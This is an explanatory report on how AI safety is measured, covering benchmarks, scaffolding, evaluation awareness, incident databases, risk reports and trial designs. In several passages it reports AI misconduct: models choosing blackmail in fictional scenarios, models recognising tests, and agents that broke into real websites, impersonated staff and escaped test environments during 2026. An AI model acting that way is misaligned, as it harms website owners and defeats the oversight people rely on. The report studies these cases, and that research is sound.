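Benchmarks can disagree without any of them being wrong, because resisting a trick and refusing a crime are different skills. AgentHarm did agree fairly well (0.72) with a separate test of whether models resist jailbreaks. But a company looking for the "safest" model could choose a different one depending on which score it used. Wang and colleagues also found that more knowledgeable models were somewhat more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, which is further evidence that more capable models aren't safer in every respect.

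### The software around the model

Researchers usually test a model by sending it a question and reading the answer. But companies often put the same model inside a scaffold, which is software that splits up tasks, calls tools or sends answers back for review. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether scaffolding changes safety scores, analysing 60,112 responses from six leading models on benchmarks of social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy, needless refusals and failures to refuse.

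When the models answered directly, 75.9% of responses were safe. The figure was 75.1% when a model could reason in several steps with simple tools, and 75.0% when a second copy criticised the first answer. In "map-reduce", the software splits a question into pieces, gives each piece to a separate call of the model and combines the results. Only 68.6% of responses were safe with this method, which is one more unsafe response for every 14 questions than with direct answers.

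Much of the drop seems to come from the test itself. Most of the benchmark questions were multiple choice, and the splitting usually removed the answer options before the pieces reached the workers. Gringras restored the options for 200 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 189 of these safely when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored. Restoring the options recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four of the five models tested, but none of it for Meta's Llama 4. People rarely attach labelled answers to their questions, so this part of the loss might not occur in ordinary use, though the rest might.

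The average also hides large differences between models. Under map-reduce, Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points on the same questions, so a single correction for scaffolding would be wrong for both.

Gringras then asked the same questions with and without answer options. On sycophancy, the models scored 33.7% with options and 53.3% without them. Of the five models, GPT-5.2 did best with options and Opus 4.6 did best without them. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge marked the others. The scaffolds were also simple versions, not commercial products. Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, but the drop under map-reduce remained when he left Opus out.

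### Judging an action and taking it

People can say that speeding is dangerous and still speed. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar gap between what AI agents say and what they do. They wrote 300 pairs of situations that differ in a single fact. In one pair, an agent is about to upload a file, and company policy permits the transfer in one version and forbids it in the other.

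They presented each situation in three ways. The model had to judge whether the action was safe, or choose between taking the action and stopping, or simply continue with the task, with other actions also available. The measure was sensitivity, which is how much the one changed fact alters the response. When the model acts, the formula is

sensitivity = P(takes the action when it is safe) − P(takes it when it is unsafe).

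A model that always acts correctly scores 100 points, and one that ignores the fact scores 0. For judgements, the formula instead uses the chance that the model blocks the action.

| Model | Judging the action | Act or stop | Continuing freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 73 | 68 | 42 |
| MiniMax | 71 | 46 | 40 |
| GLM | 59 | 36 | 2 |
| Gemma | 55 | 28 | 20 |
| Mistral | 54 | 45 | 38 |
| DeepSeek | 53 | 41 | 11 |

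All six models did worst when they continued the task freely. The most striking case was GLM, which blocked 59% of the unsafe actions and almost none of the safe ones when asked for a judgement, but took 98% of the unsafe actions when left to continue the task. A test of its judgement would have been nearly useless for predicting its actions.

Unlike free continuation, the act-or-stop version presents the choice as a checkpoint and removes the other options. A further experiment tested these two changes separately. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint raised sensitivity in every model, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. Removing the other options raised it in some models and lowered it in others, even though the models hardly ever chose those options when they had them.

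A developer that tests an agent with checkpoints and releases it without them will therefore overstate its safety. But a developer could build the checkpoints into the product, and then the better score would be the relevant one. *SameFact* measured only the agent's first response, so the agent might still have corrected itself later. It also tested none of the leading closed models, which may have a smaller gap.

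### From single steps to the finished task

Most tests of whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon also measure only part of the risk. They ask a model difficult questions about laboratory work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether a beginner using o3 could do the laboratory work.

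*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial run by the research organisation Active Site. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked on harmless tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus. All could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

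Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was well within chance. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without. Yet the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group. (The 21 steps are not 21 separate pieces of evidence, because someone who gets further in a task is ahead at every later step too.)

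Testing a single step of a project can understate the danger of AI help with the whole. Suppose a project has five steps, and a beginner has a 60% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If AI raises the chance for each step to 70%, the chance of finishing roughly doubles to 17%, but a test of any single step would show only the rise from 60% to 70%.

Now suppose the fifth step needs manual skill and only 1% of beginners manage it. If AI raises the success rate on each of the other four steps from 60% to 90%, four of the five tests would look alarming, but the chance of finishing all five steps would rise only from about 0.13% to 0.66%. Tests of single steps would then greatly overstate the absolute danger, though the risk would still be about five times what it was.

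Active Site's trial couldn't reliably tell these cases apart, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the evidence from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence against a huge effect but only weak evidence against a moderate one.

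If access to the unfiltered models of mid-2025 hardly increased the number of beginners who finished, even a perfect filter on those models would have stopped few beginners.

That reasoning may not apply to current models, which are much more capable than those in the trial, and people have since had more practice using AI. The participants also weren't the most skilled users, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In METR's account, a researcher who worked on the trial warns that such trials may understate what a determined person can get from AI. On the other hand, participants were given a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial's results also don't cover experts, whom AI may help with different steps.

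### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All these tests rely on models behaving the same way in a test as they do with real users. That has become less reliable as an assumption, because models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of safety tests and of real conversations and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's closed models, the newest did best.

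The models were answering a direct question, so this shows that they can recognise a test, not that they do so unprompted or behave differently when they do. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's internal signals that it was in a test. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another study it cites, adding or removing statements such as "this is probably a test" from the reasoning of open-weight models had little or no effect on their answers.

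A model that recognizes a test may behave better because it is being tested, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The first case is more worrying for judging a safety technique. If training teaches a model to behave well mainly in situations that look like tests, its score improves but harm does not change, so β in the equation for surrogates would be close to zero.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated.

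### How to learn more from a test

Developers can easily check for some of these problems. Running R-Judge on a program that always answers "unsafe" would have exposed the flaw in the benchmark's main score in minutes. Reporting a benchmark's correlation with capability, as Ren and colleagues recommend, requires only the scores of a few dozen models. Developers can also test the product people will use, including its scaffold, tools and checkpoints, instead of the model alone.

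The developer of a model called Beam checked whether its safety tests looked realistic by counting how often the model wrote that it was being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found about the same rate in most of the safety tests as in real traffic, with a jailbreak test as the exception. The report notes that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A score also becomes more informative when developers combine it with how often each kind of request occurs. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests a model fails to refuse by that request's share of real conversations. The table applies their formula to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku. (For the last two rows, the paper prints different results, which don't follow from its own formula.)

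| Type of request | Refused in the test | Requests per million queries | Not refused, per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,010 |

The model refused sexual requests more reliably than violent ones, but it still answered about six times as many sexual requests because people make them far more often. A developer that looked only at refusal rates would have worked on violent requests first. These counts do not measure harm, and one answer about self-harm may do more damage than a thousand answers to sexual requests. The calculation also assumes that the test's requests resemble the ones people make.

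None of these steps measures β, the amount by which harm changes when a score changes. Estimating it requires studies that measure both the score and something much closer to harm. METR proposes running trials like Active Site's about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run on every new model. If beginners finished more often with models that had higher biology scores, the benchmark would earn some trust as a surrogate. If scores kept rising but the number who finished did not, developers would know to stop relying on the benchmark for this purpose.

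The same approach could test safeguards. Researchers could give one group a model with its filter and another group the same model without it, and see whether the filters that score best also leave the fewest people able to finish the laboratory tasks. Active Site compared people who had access to AI with people who didn't, so it didn't test a safeguard. A trial of filters would still count completed tasks rather than attacks, but that measure is several steps closer to attacks than a count of refused questions.

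## Which outcomes would show whether AI risk is falling?

Medical trials often count deaths from all causes. The measure is crude, but death is unambiguous, rich countries register nearly every death, and the total includes deaths caused by the treatment itself. Doctors also don't have to decide what each patient died of.

No single measure shows whether AI risk is falling. Most AI harms aren't deaths, and death certificates don't show whether a chatbot or a driver-assistance system played a part. Researchers have to piece the trend together from partial records. The broadest are the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, and the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

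| Record | What it counts | Who reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms from AI in the real world | Editors and the public, mostly from news stories | Harm that nobody writes about |
| OECD monitor | News events about AI harm or possible harm | Software that sorts news articles | Harm that nobody writes about |
| Official crime figures | Complaints and tips | Victims and internet companies | Victims who don't complain or don't notice the AI |
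| Developers' misuse reports | Cases a company chooses to describe | The company | Misuse on other systems, and misuse it didn't find |
| Reports required by law | Serious incidents, as each law defines them | Developers | Most everyday harm, such as scams |

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, which draws on Stanford University's AI Index, gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. (TechRound reports a count of 346 for 2025 from the same database.) The pace has picked up since. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new entries between November 2025 and January 2026, and 148 in the roundup for May to July. By mid-November, the newest entry on the front page was number 1828, about 210 higher than the last entry in the May to July roundup.

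But these dates show when editors added the entries, and some of the events are much older. The May to July batch includes a 2021 wrongful arrest and a 2022 dispute about petrol prices. At least 15 of its 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed manipulated election videos there and worked backwards through the local news. He warns that such clusters partly reflect what the editors researched and don't measure how often harm occurs.

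Each entry also counts once, however serious the incident. The same batch has one entry for a college graduation where an AI system skipped some students' names, one for a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved, and one for a Taiwanese gang that allegedly cheated more than 20,000 people in a romance scam. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a project that uses language models to grade the severity of the database's incidents, which helps with this problem but doesn't add missing incidents.

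The OECD's monitor is much larger, with about 19,660 entries on 6 December 2026. According to *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor relies on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Help Net Security reports that the monthly count of incidents reached 435 at the start of 2026.

The monitor includes "hazards", meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, and its software applies the term broadly. Of 17 entries dated 4 and 5 December, 11 were hazards. One was a speech by the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, and another was a $10 million fund to protect cryptocurrencies against AI. A fall in the price of bitcoin, which investors blamed partly on AI, appears twice. The OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) is an entry for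 Anthropic's publication of its own risk report. A company can therefore raise the count by disclosing risks that may not have been recorded if it had kept quiet.

The OECD says AI incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence of greater safety, because the share would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' products and profits. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts coverage into 14 themes and has the same limitation, because a theme's share can fall when editors lose interest in it.

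### Fraud and abuse imagery

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats individual cases of AI-enabled fraud and sexual imagery as well established, but finds little systematic data on how common or severe such cases are.

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded losses of about $16.6 billion in 2024 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Its 2025 report attributed about $893 million of those losses to roughly 22,000 complaints involving AI. The real figure is probably higher, because many victims of a cloned voice or a machine-written email never learn that AI was involved. Estimates also vary enormously with the definition. One entry in the OECD's monitor cites losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year (very roughly $10 billion) from AI-enabled crime in Brazil. That is many times the FBI's figure for AI-related losses, even though the US economy is much larger.

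Total fraud losses are more like deaths from all causes, because nobody has to judge whether AI played a part. But they have the same dilution problem as the Oregon lottery. If AI is involved in 4% of losses, as the FBI's figures imply, halving AI-enabled fraud would lower the total by 2%. Nobody would notice that drop, because the total rose by about a quarter in a single year.

Reports of child sexual abuse imagery show that a change in reporting can badly distort a trend. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, received about 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the great majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had searched data it gathered for training AI and found known abuse images in it. Most of the 2025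 increase therefore reflects one company's search rather than new AI-made material.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts examine the material themselves, found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. Its count also depends on how hard the analysts look, but extra searching could hardly explain a rise that large, and video generators improved a great deal over the same period.

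### What developers report

The misuse reports from Google and OpenAI describe particular criminals in detail, but they are a poor measure of whether misuse is rising or falling. The companies choose which cases to include, and a company that hires more investigators can find more misuse even if there is less of it.

Legal reporting duties should eventually produce better figures on incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for these models since 2 August 2026.

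So far the public has seen scattered cases but no totals. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) reports that in September the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI about a May episode in which thousands of the company's agents allegedly took control of a German website. In October the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

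The Act may not cover those break-ins. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations, but that legal experts question whether the Act applies, because the agents escaped during tests and the Act exempts research. If the experts are right, an official count of serious incidents could leave out some of the year's most alarming ones.

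California's SB 53 requires developers of leading models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are mostly events that cause death or injury, but a model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts if the way it does so clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. According to the text of the law published by Counsel Stack, a report must include why the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

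Section 22757.13 of California's *Business and Professions Code* requires the first annual report on these incidents by 1 January 2027, so there is no total yet, and comparing two years won't be possible until 2028. Even then, a rise might only mean that companies had learned what to report. After a few years, the figures should become more useful than news counts, provided the legal definition stays the same.

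### How the same record can show a rise or a fall

Suppose an AI system causes 200 reported incidents in one year and 300 in the next. Two incidents in the first year and six in the second are serious and cost $10 million each. The others cost $10,000 each.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported incidents | 200 | 300 | +50% |
| Users | 100 million | 120 million | +20% |
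| Uses | 1 billion | 2 billion | +100% |
| Incidents per million users | 2.0 | 2.5 | +25% |
| Incidents per million uses | 0.20 | 0.15 | −25% |
| Total cost | $22.0 million | $62.9 million | +186% |
| Cost per million uses | $22,000 | $31,500 | +43% |

A developer could truthfully report that incidents per use had fallen by a quarter. A critic could answer that average harm per use had risen by 43%, because serious incidents tripled while use only doubled. But the critic's figure depends on eight serious incidents, so chance could explain much of the increase.

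AI incidents probably rose more slowly than AI use in 2025. Entries in the AI Incident Database rose by 55%, while weekly ChatGPT users grew from about 300 million in December 2024 to 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI. The comparison is loose because the database also covers robotaxis, facial recognition and much else.

The right measure of harm depends on the question. Harm per use best measures whether a system has become safer to operate. Harm per user matters more to someone deciding whether to adopt it, and total harm matters for aggregate risk. AI agents make "uses" harder to define. A person who might once have asked a chatbot 50 questions to build a website now gives an agent one instruction. Incidents per instruction would then rise fiftyfold even if each website carried the same risk, so incidents per completed task would be a fairer comparison.

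Weighting harms by severity requires a moral choice. Dollars measure the harm from fraud fairly well, but someone has to decide how many stolen savings accounts equal one death. A trend that holds under several reasonable sets of weights deserves more trust than one that appears only under a particular set.

The share of incidents that people report can also change. If people report 10% of incidents in the first year and 20% in the second, a rise from 200 to 300 reports means that actual incidents fell from 2,000 to 1,500. Criminologists deal with this by asking a random sample of people every year whether they have been victims of crime, using the same questions each time. A similar survey could track AI-enabled fraud independently of police reports and news coverage, though it would miss victims who don't know that AI was involved.

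Finally, some of the harm involving AI would have happened without it. A gang that now uses cloned voices may have run telephone scams for years, and only the increase in what it steals is due to AI. Incident counts also leave out harm that AI prevents. The May to July batch of the AI Incident Database includes many robotaxi accidents, but not the crashes that human drivers would have caused on the same trips. If robotaxis were safer than the drivers they replaced, AI incidents on the roads would rise while road deaths fell. Total road deaths would reflect that benefit, but researchers would need a comparison group to work out how much of any change is due to AI, let alone to a safety technique.

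### Disasters that have not happened

None of these records can track a catastrophe that has never occurred. The absence of catastrophes is some evidence of safety, and statisticians have a simple way to calculate how strong that evidence is.

Suppose a disaster has the same chance p of happening in each of n independent trials, such as years. The chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

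(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), so pn must be about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

After ten years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on yearly risk is about 26%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without one. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 99% likely if the yearly risk were 0.1%, 90% likely if it were 1%, and 35% likely if it were 10%. Such a decade is therefore modest evidence against a 10% yearly risk and barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

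Counting uses of AI instead of years does little to rule out a catastrophe. A trillion uses without one would put the upper bound on the risk at three catastrophes per trillion uses, so if people used AI another trillion times the next year, the bound would still allow for three. It also assumes that uses are independent and that the risk per use stays the same, but a new model or a newly discovered jailbreak can change the risk of millions of uses at once.

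### Near misses

Safety engineers study near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't, because they are far more common than disasters, so a change in their number shows up sooner. For example, entry 1828 in the AI Incident Database describes AI agents that tried to exploit the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated staff in late October, during safety tests run by another organisation, Trajectory Labs.

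The break-ins of summer 2026 are a rarer case in which we know both the number of near misses and the number of opportunities for one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a critique of the company's August 2026 report, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Claude had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three of those cases, or about one in 47,000. If Anthropic repeated the evaluation with a new model in a sealed copy of the internet, the result would be much easier to interpret than a change in the number of news stories.

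But Anthropic found the three break-ins only when it searched its records after OpenAI's incident. The search raised its count from zero to three, though Claude's behaviour had not changed. A developer that monitors its agents badly will report few near misses. An increase in reports can therefore be a good sign, at least until monitoring is so thorough that little is left to find.

Near misses also need some known connection to disasters. Since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme that examines malfunctions at reactors and estimates the chance that each could have led to damage to the reactor's core. Events with a high enough chance count as "precursors". Adding the chances gives a rough estimate of risk:

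expected disasters = Σ P(disaster | precursor).

If reactors had twenty malfunctions a year, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of leading to core damage, the expected number of core-damage accidents would be 0.0002 a year. Engineers can estimate those chances because they know which other pumps and valves would have had to fail. Nobody has mapped the steps from an AI incident to a catastrophe in the same way. An agent that breaks into a website might be one step from a catastrophe, twenty steps away, or not on a path to one at all.

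### Risk models and expert surveys

A quantitative risk model tries to supply the missing diagram by breaking a disaster into parts and estimating each part separately. Anthropic's August report takes this approach to misalignment. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left after safeguards.

Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. If each of the three terms could be ten times higher or lower than the best estimate, the product could be off by a factor of up to a thousand in either direction. The formula is more useful for finding weak points than for estimating risk. The last term, for example, depends on Anthropic noticing bad behaviour in time, and the three break-ins it overlooked are evidence that it might not.

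Researchers could also ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer questions separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own, usually over several rounds. This lets them learn from each other with less pressure to agree with whoever is most senior or talks the most.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study that RAND ran in January and February 2025. Over three rounds of questions, 24 experts based in the United States judged how desirable and feasible 11 categories of law and policy were for reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe.

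They were not optimistic about most options and became more sceptical about feasibility over successive rounds. They rated voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks as the most promising, and mandatory audits, mandatory standards and government restrictions on particular actors as the least. They thought comprehensive federal measures were unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest that well-designed disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers could help sooner.

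The study can help people choose between policies, but it doesn't estimate the probability of catastrophe, so repeating it would not show whether risk is falling. The panel was also small, and its members answered before the EU could enforce its rules on leading models and well before the break-ins of 2026.

A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), did ask about probabilities, questioning 272 experts from several countries in three rounds in late 2025. According to MIT's summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years on current trends. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. Airia, an AI software company, reports that no risk fell below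 5% even when the experts assumed that the world took pragmatic precautions.

These figures are hard to turn into a total. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 85%.

If they were 18 descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be as low as 10%. The financial threshold also puts a large cyberattack in the same class as a million deaths. Asking the same experts the same questions every year would show whether they were becoming more or less worried. But their worry might depend more on the news than on the danger, and there are no past AI catastrophes to check their judgement against.

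### Do developers add up the risk?

AI developers know more than outsiders about their own models and safeguards, so they are well placed to combine all this evidence. Anthropic's policy now commits it to publishing risk reports that include "an assessment of the overall level of risk". The first, *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in February and covers four threats.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating |
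|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or escapes control | Very low |
| AI helps individuals or small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps better-resourced groups make new kinds | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

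Anthropic assesses its safeguards against each threat together. For known weapons, it considers classifiers, checks on users with special access, searches for jailbreaks and protection against theft of the model, then gives one rating for the remaining risk. This improves on listing test scores because the company has to say how much danger it thinks is left.

The summary rates each threat's risk as low but gives no figure for the total, and verbal ratings can't be added to produce one. If "very low" means 0.01% and "low" means 0.1%, the four risks add up to about 0.13%. If they mean 1% and 5%, the sum is about 8%, roughly sixty times as much. The threats also overlap. Anthropic prioritizes sabotage because it could raise the likelihood of the other disasters by half or more.

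The report addresses two kinds of risk beyond the company. The "marginal" risk is what Anthropic's systems add to the danger from other developers' systems, and the "absolute" risk is what the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. Aggregate risk differs from both because other developers have different models and, in some cases, weaker protections. No single company has the information to calculate it.

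Outside review has found weaknesses even in the separate ratings. The rating for automated research rested largely on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because it was small and because of how Anthropic framed the questions.

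Anthropic's second report, in August, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security specialist, the company also judged the risk from known weapons to be higher than before, after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. This second change corrected a rating that had been too favourable, and Anthropic deserves credit for saying so. A trend in the ratings therefore mixes changes in risk with changes in what the company knows.

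Anthropic's knowledge may also be getting worse in some areas. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident" in assessing its strongest internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer detect improvements in ability. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the company's report leaves hacking out of its main threats, given the summer's break-ins.

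Numerical ranges, even wide ones, would make these reports more useful. If Anthropic gave a range for each threat, such as a 0.01% to 1% yearly chance of a given disaster, outsiders could add the threats together, compare the total with other developers' estimates, and see which safeguard it depended on most. Because of the 3/n bound, nobody could verify such estimates within a lifetime from a record without disasters. But Anthropic could also forecast more common events, such as how many serious jailbreaks or break-ins it expects over the next six months, and readers could check those forecasts against the next report.

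## Could the total effect of AI safety techniques be tested by experiment?

Records of harm rarely show how much a safety technique contributed to a rise or fall, because models, users and criminals all change at the same time. Random assignment would solve this, but nobody seems to have used it to measure the combined effect of many AI safety techniques. However, researchers have tried most of the necessary designs on online platforms or in smaller studies of AI.

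### An AI version of the RAND experiment

The closest AI equivalent of RAND's insurance experiment would randomly assign people to either a full set of safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account checks, or a smaller set. Researchers would follow people rather than accounts and count the harm they cause or suffer through any AI system. If a chatbot refuses to write a fraudulent email and the user gets it from an open-weight model, that fraud would still count, so the result would include the effect of people switching systems. The main comparison would be the intention-to-treat effect, which means people who abandon the safer system would still be analyzed in the group they were assigned to.

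Technology companies already use a simple version of this design. Spotify's *Cumulative holdback evaluation* describes withholding all recent product changes from a small share of users to measure the combined effect of those changes. Ten changes that each raised a metric by 1% may together raise it by much more or much less than 10%.

One reason is that companies keep the changes that did best in tests, and some of those did well by luck. Suppose a company tests 1,000 useless changes at the usual 5% level of significance. About 25 will look beneficial by chance, and adding up their results gives a large imaginary gain. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) compared 167 experiments at Meta with later repeats. Their correction, which shrinks results that could easily be luck, reduced the average error by about a fifth. A developer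 that keeps the safety techniques with the best test scores faces the same problem.

Meta also took part in one of the most relevant experiments on harmful content, described in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). For three months around the 2020 US election, researchers studied nearly 16,000 consenting users and, for half of them, removed posts by sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught spreading falsehoods. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of ten outcomes changed measurably, including belief in false claims and political polarisation.

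Like RAND, this experiment measured a marginal effect. From early November, Meta had 63 emergency measures in place for all users, which by one estimate had already cut untrustworthy content by about 24%. The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day. To measure the total effect of safeguards, researchers would need a comparison group with almost no safeguards.

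### Why assign whole groups?

Comparing individuals can mislead when one person's treatment affects someone else's result. For example, a user with a strict filter might borrow a friend's unfiltered account, which would make a useful filter look weak.

An experiment can also overstate a safeguard's benefit. Suppose ten gangs compete for 100 people in a town who will each fall for the first convincing scam they receive. A safeguard halves the number of messages a gang can send, but the gangs send so many that even if all ten were slowed, they would still reach 90 of the 100. If researchers apply the safeguard to only five gangs, those five catch about half as many victims as the others. The study then reports a 50% fall, although slowing all ten gangs would reduce the number of victims by only 10%. *Limiting Bias from Test-Control Interference* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) cites a real case at eBay,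 where ignoring such interference made marketing emails look about twice as beneficial as they were.

The remedy is to randomly assign whole groups whose members mostly affect each other. Breza, Stanford and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel*, did this with Facebook advertisements in which doctors and nurses asked people to stay home for Thanksgiving and Christmas in 2020. They randomly divided 820 American counties into two sets, and showed the advertisements in 75% of postal areas in one set and 25% in the other. In the counties with more advertising, people travelled about one percentage point less in the days before the holidays. Covid infections fell by 3.5% in the postal areas that got the advertisements (confidence interval 0.7 to 6.2%). Someone who stays home also protects neighbours who never saw the advertisement,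 so a comparison of individuals would have missed part of the benefit.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, report a trial in Kenya of AI Consult, a tool that checks clinicians' notes and warns them about possible mistakes. The tool is a safety measure for medicine rather than for AI, but the trial measured both clinicians' decisions, which the tool is meant to improve, and harm to patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians, each with a group of patients, instead of assigning patients individually, because a clinician who had used the tool for one patient might apply its advice to the next. Reviewers were more likely to approve the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those clinicians' patients, compared with 2.0% of other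 clinicians' patients. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, though the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) used two rounds of random assignment to test whether a chatbot's effects spread to patients who didn't use it. The researchers randomly divided 179 doctors, then gave the chatbot to randomly chosen patients of 117 of them. They could then compare two groups of patients without the chatbot: those whose doctors had other patients using it, and those whose doctors didn't. An AI safety trial could randomly assign companies first, then employees within them.

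Group assignment works best when the harm stays within the group. If an American state required a safeguard against chatbots that encourage self-harm, most of the benefit would show up in that state. But requiring a fraud filter on AI systems in the state would do little to protect its residents from gangs abroad. To test the filter, researchers would have to assign it to the AI systems the gangs use, and the victims could be anywhere.

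### How many people would it take?

If one user in 10,000 suffers harm (p) and a bundle of safeguards prevents a fifth of it (r), the formula used for the Medicaid studies gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16/(p·r²) = 16/(0.0001 × 0.2²) = 4 million.

If the bundle covers only half of people's AI use, and half of the harm it blocks happens through other systems instead, the fall in harm shrinks from 20% to 5%. Each group then needs 64 million people.

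| People harmed during the study | Needed per group for a 20% fall | Needed per group for a 5% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 40,000 | 640,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400,000 | 6.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 million | 64 million |
| 1 in a million | 400 million | 6.4 billion |

Assigning whole towns raises the required sample size further, because people in the same town tend to have similar risks. The sample size is multiplied by 1 + (g − 1) × c, where g is the number of people per town and c is the share of the variation in harm that comes from differences between towns. With 10,000 people per town and c at just 0.0001, the sample doubles from 4 million to 8 million people in each group, or 800 towns.

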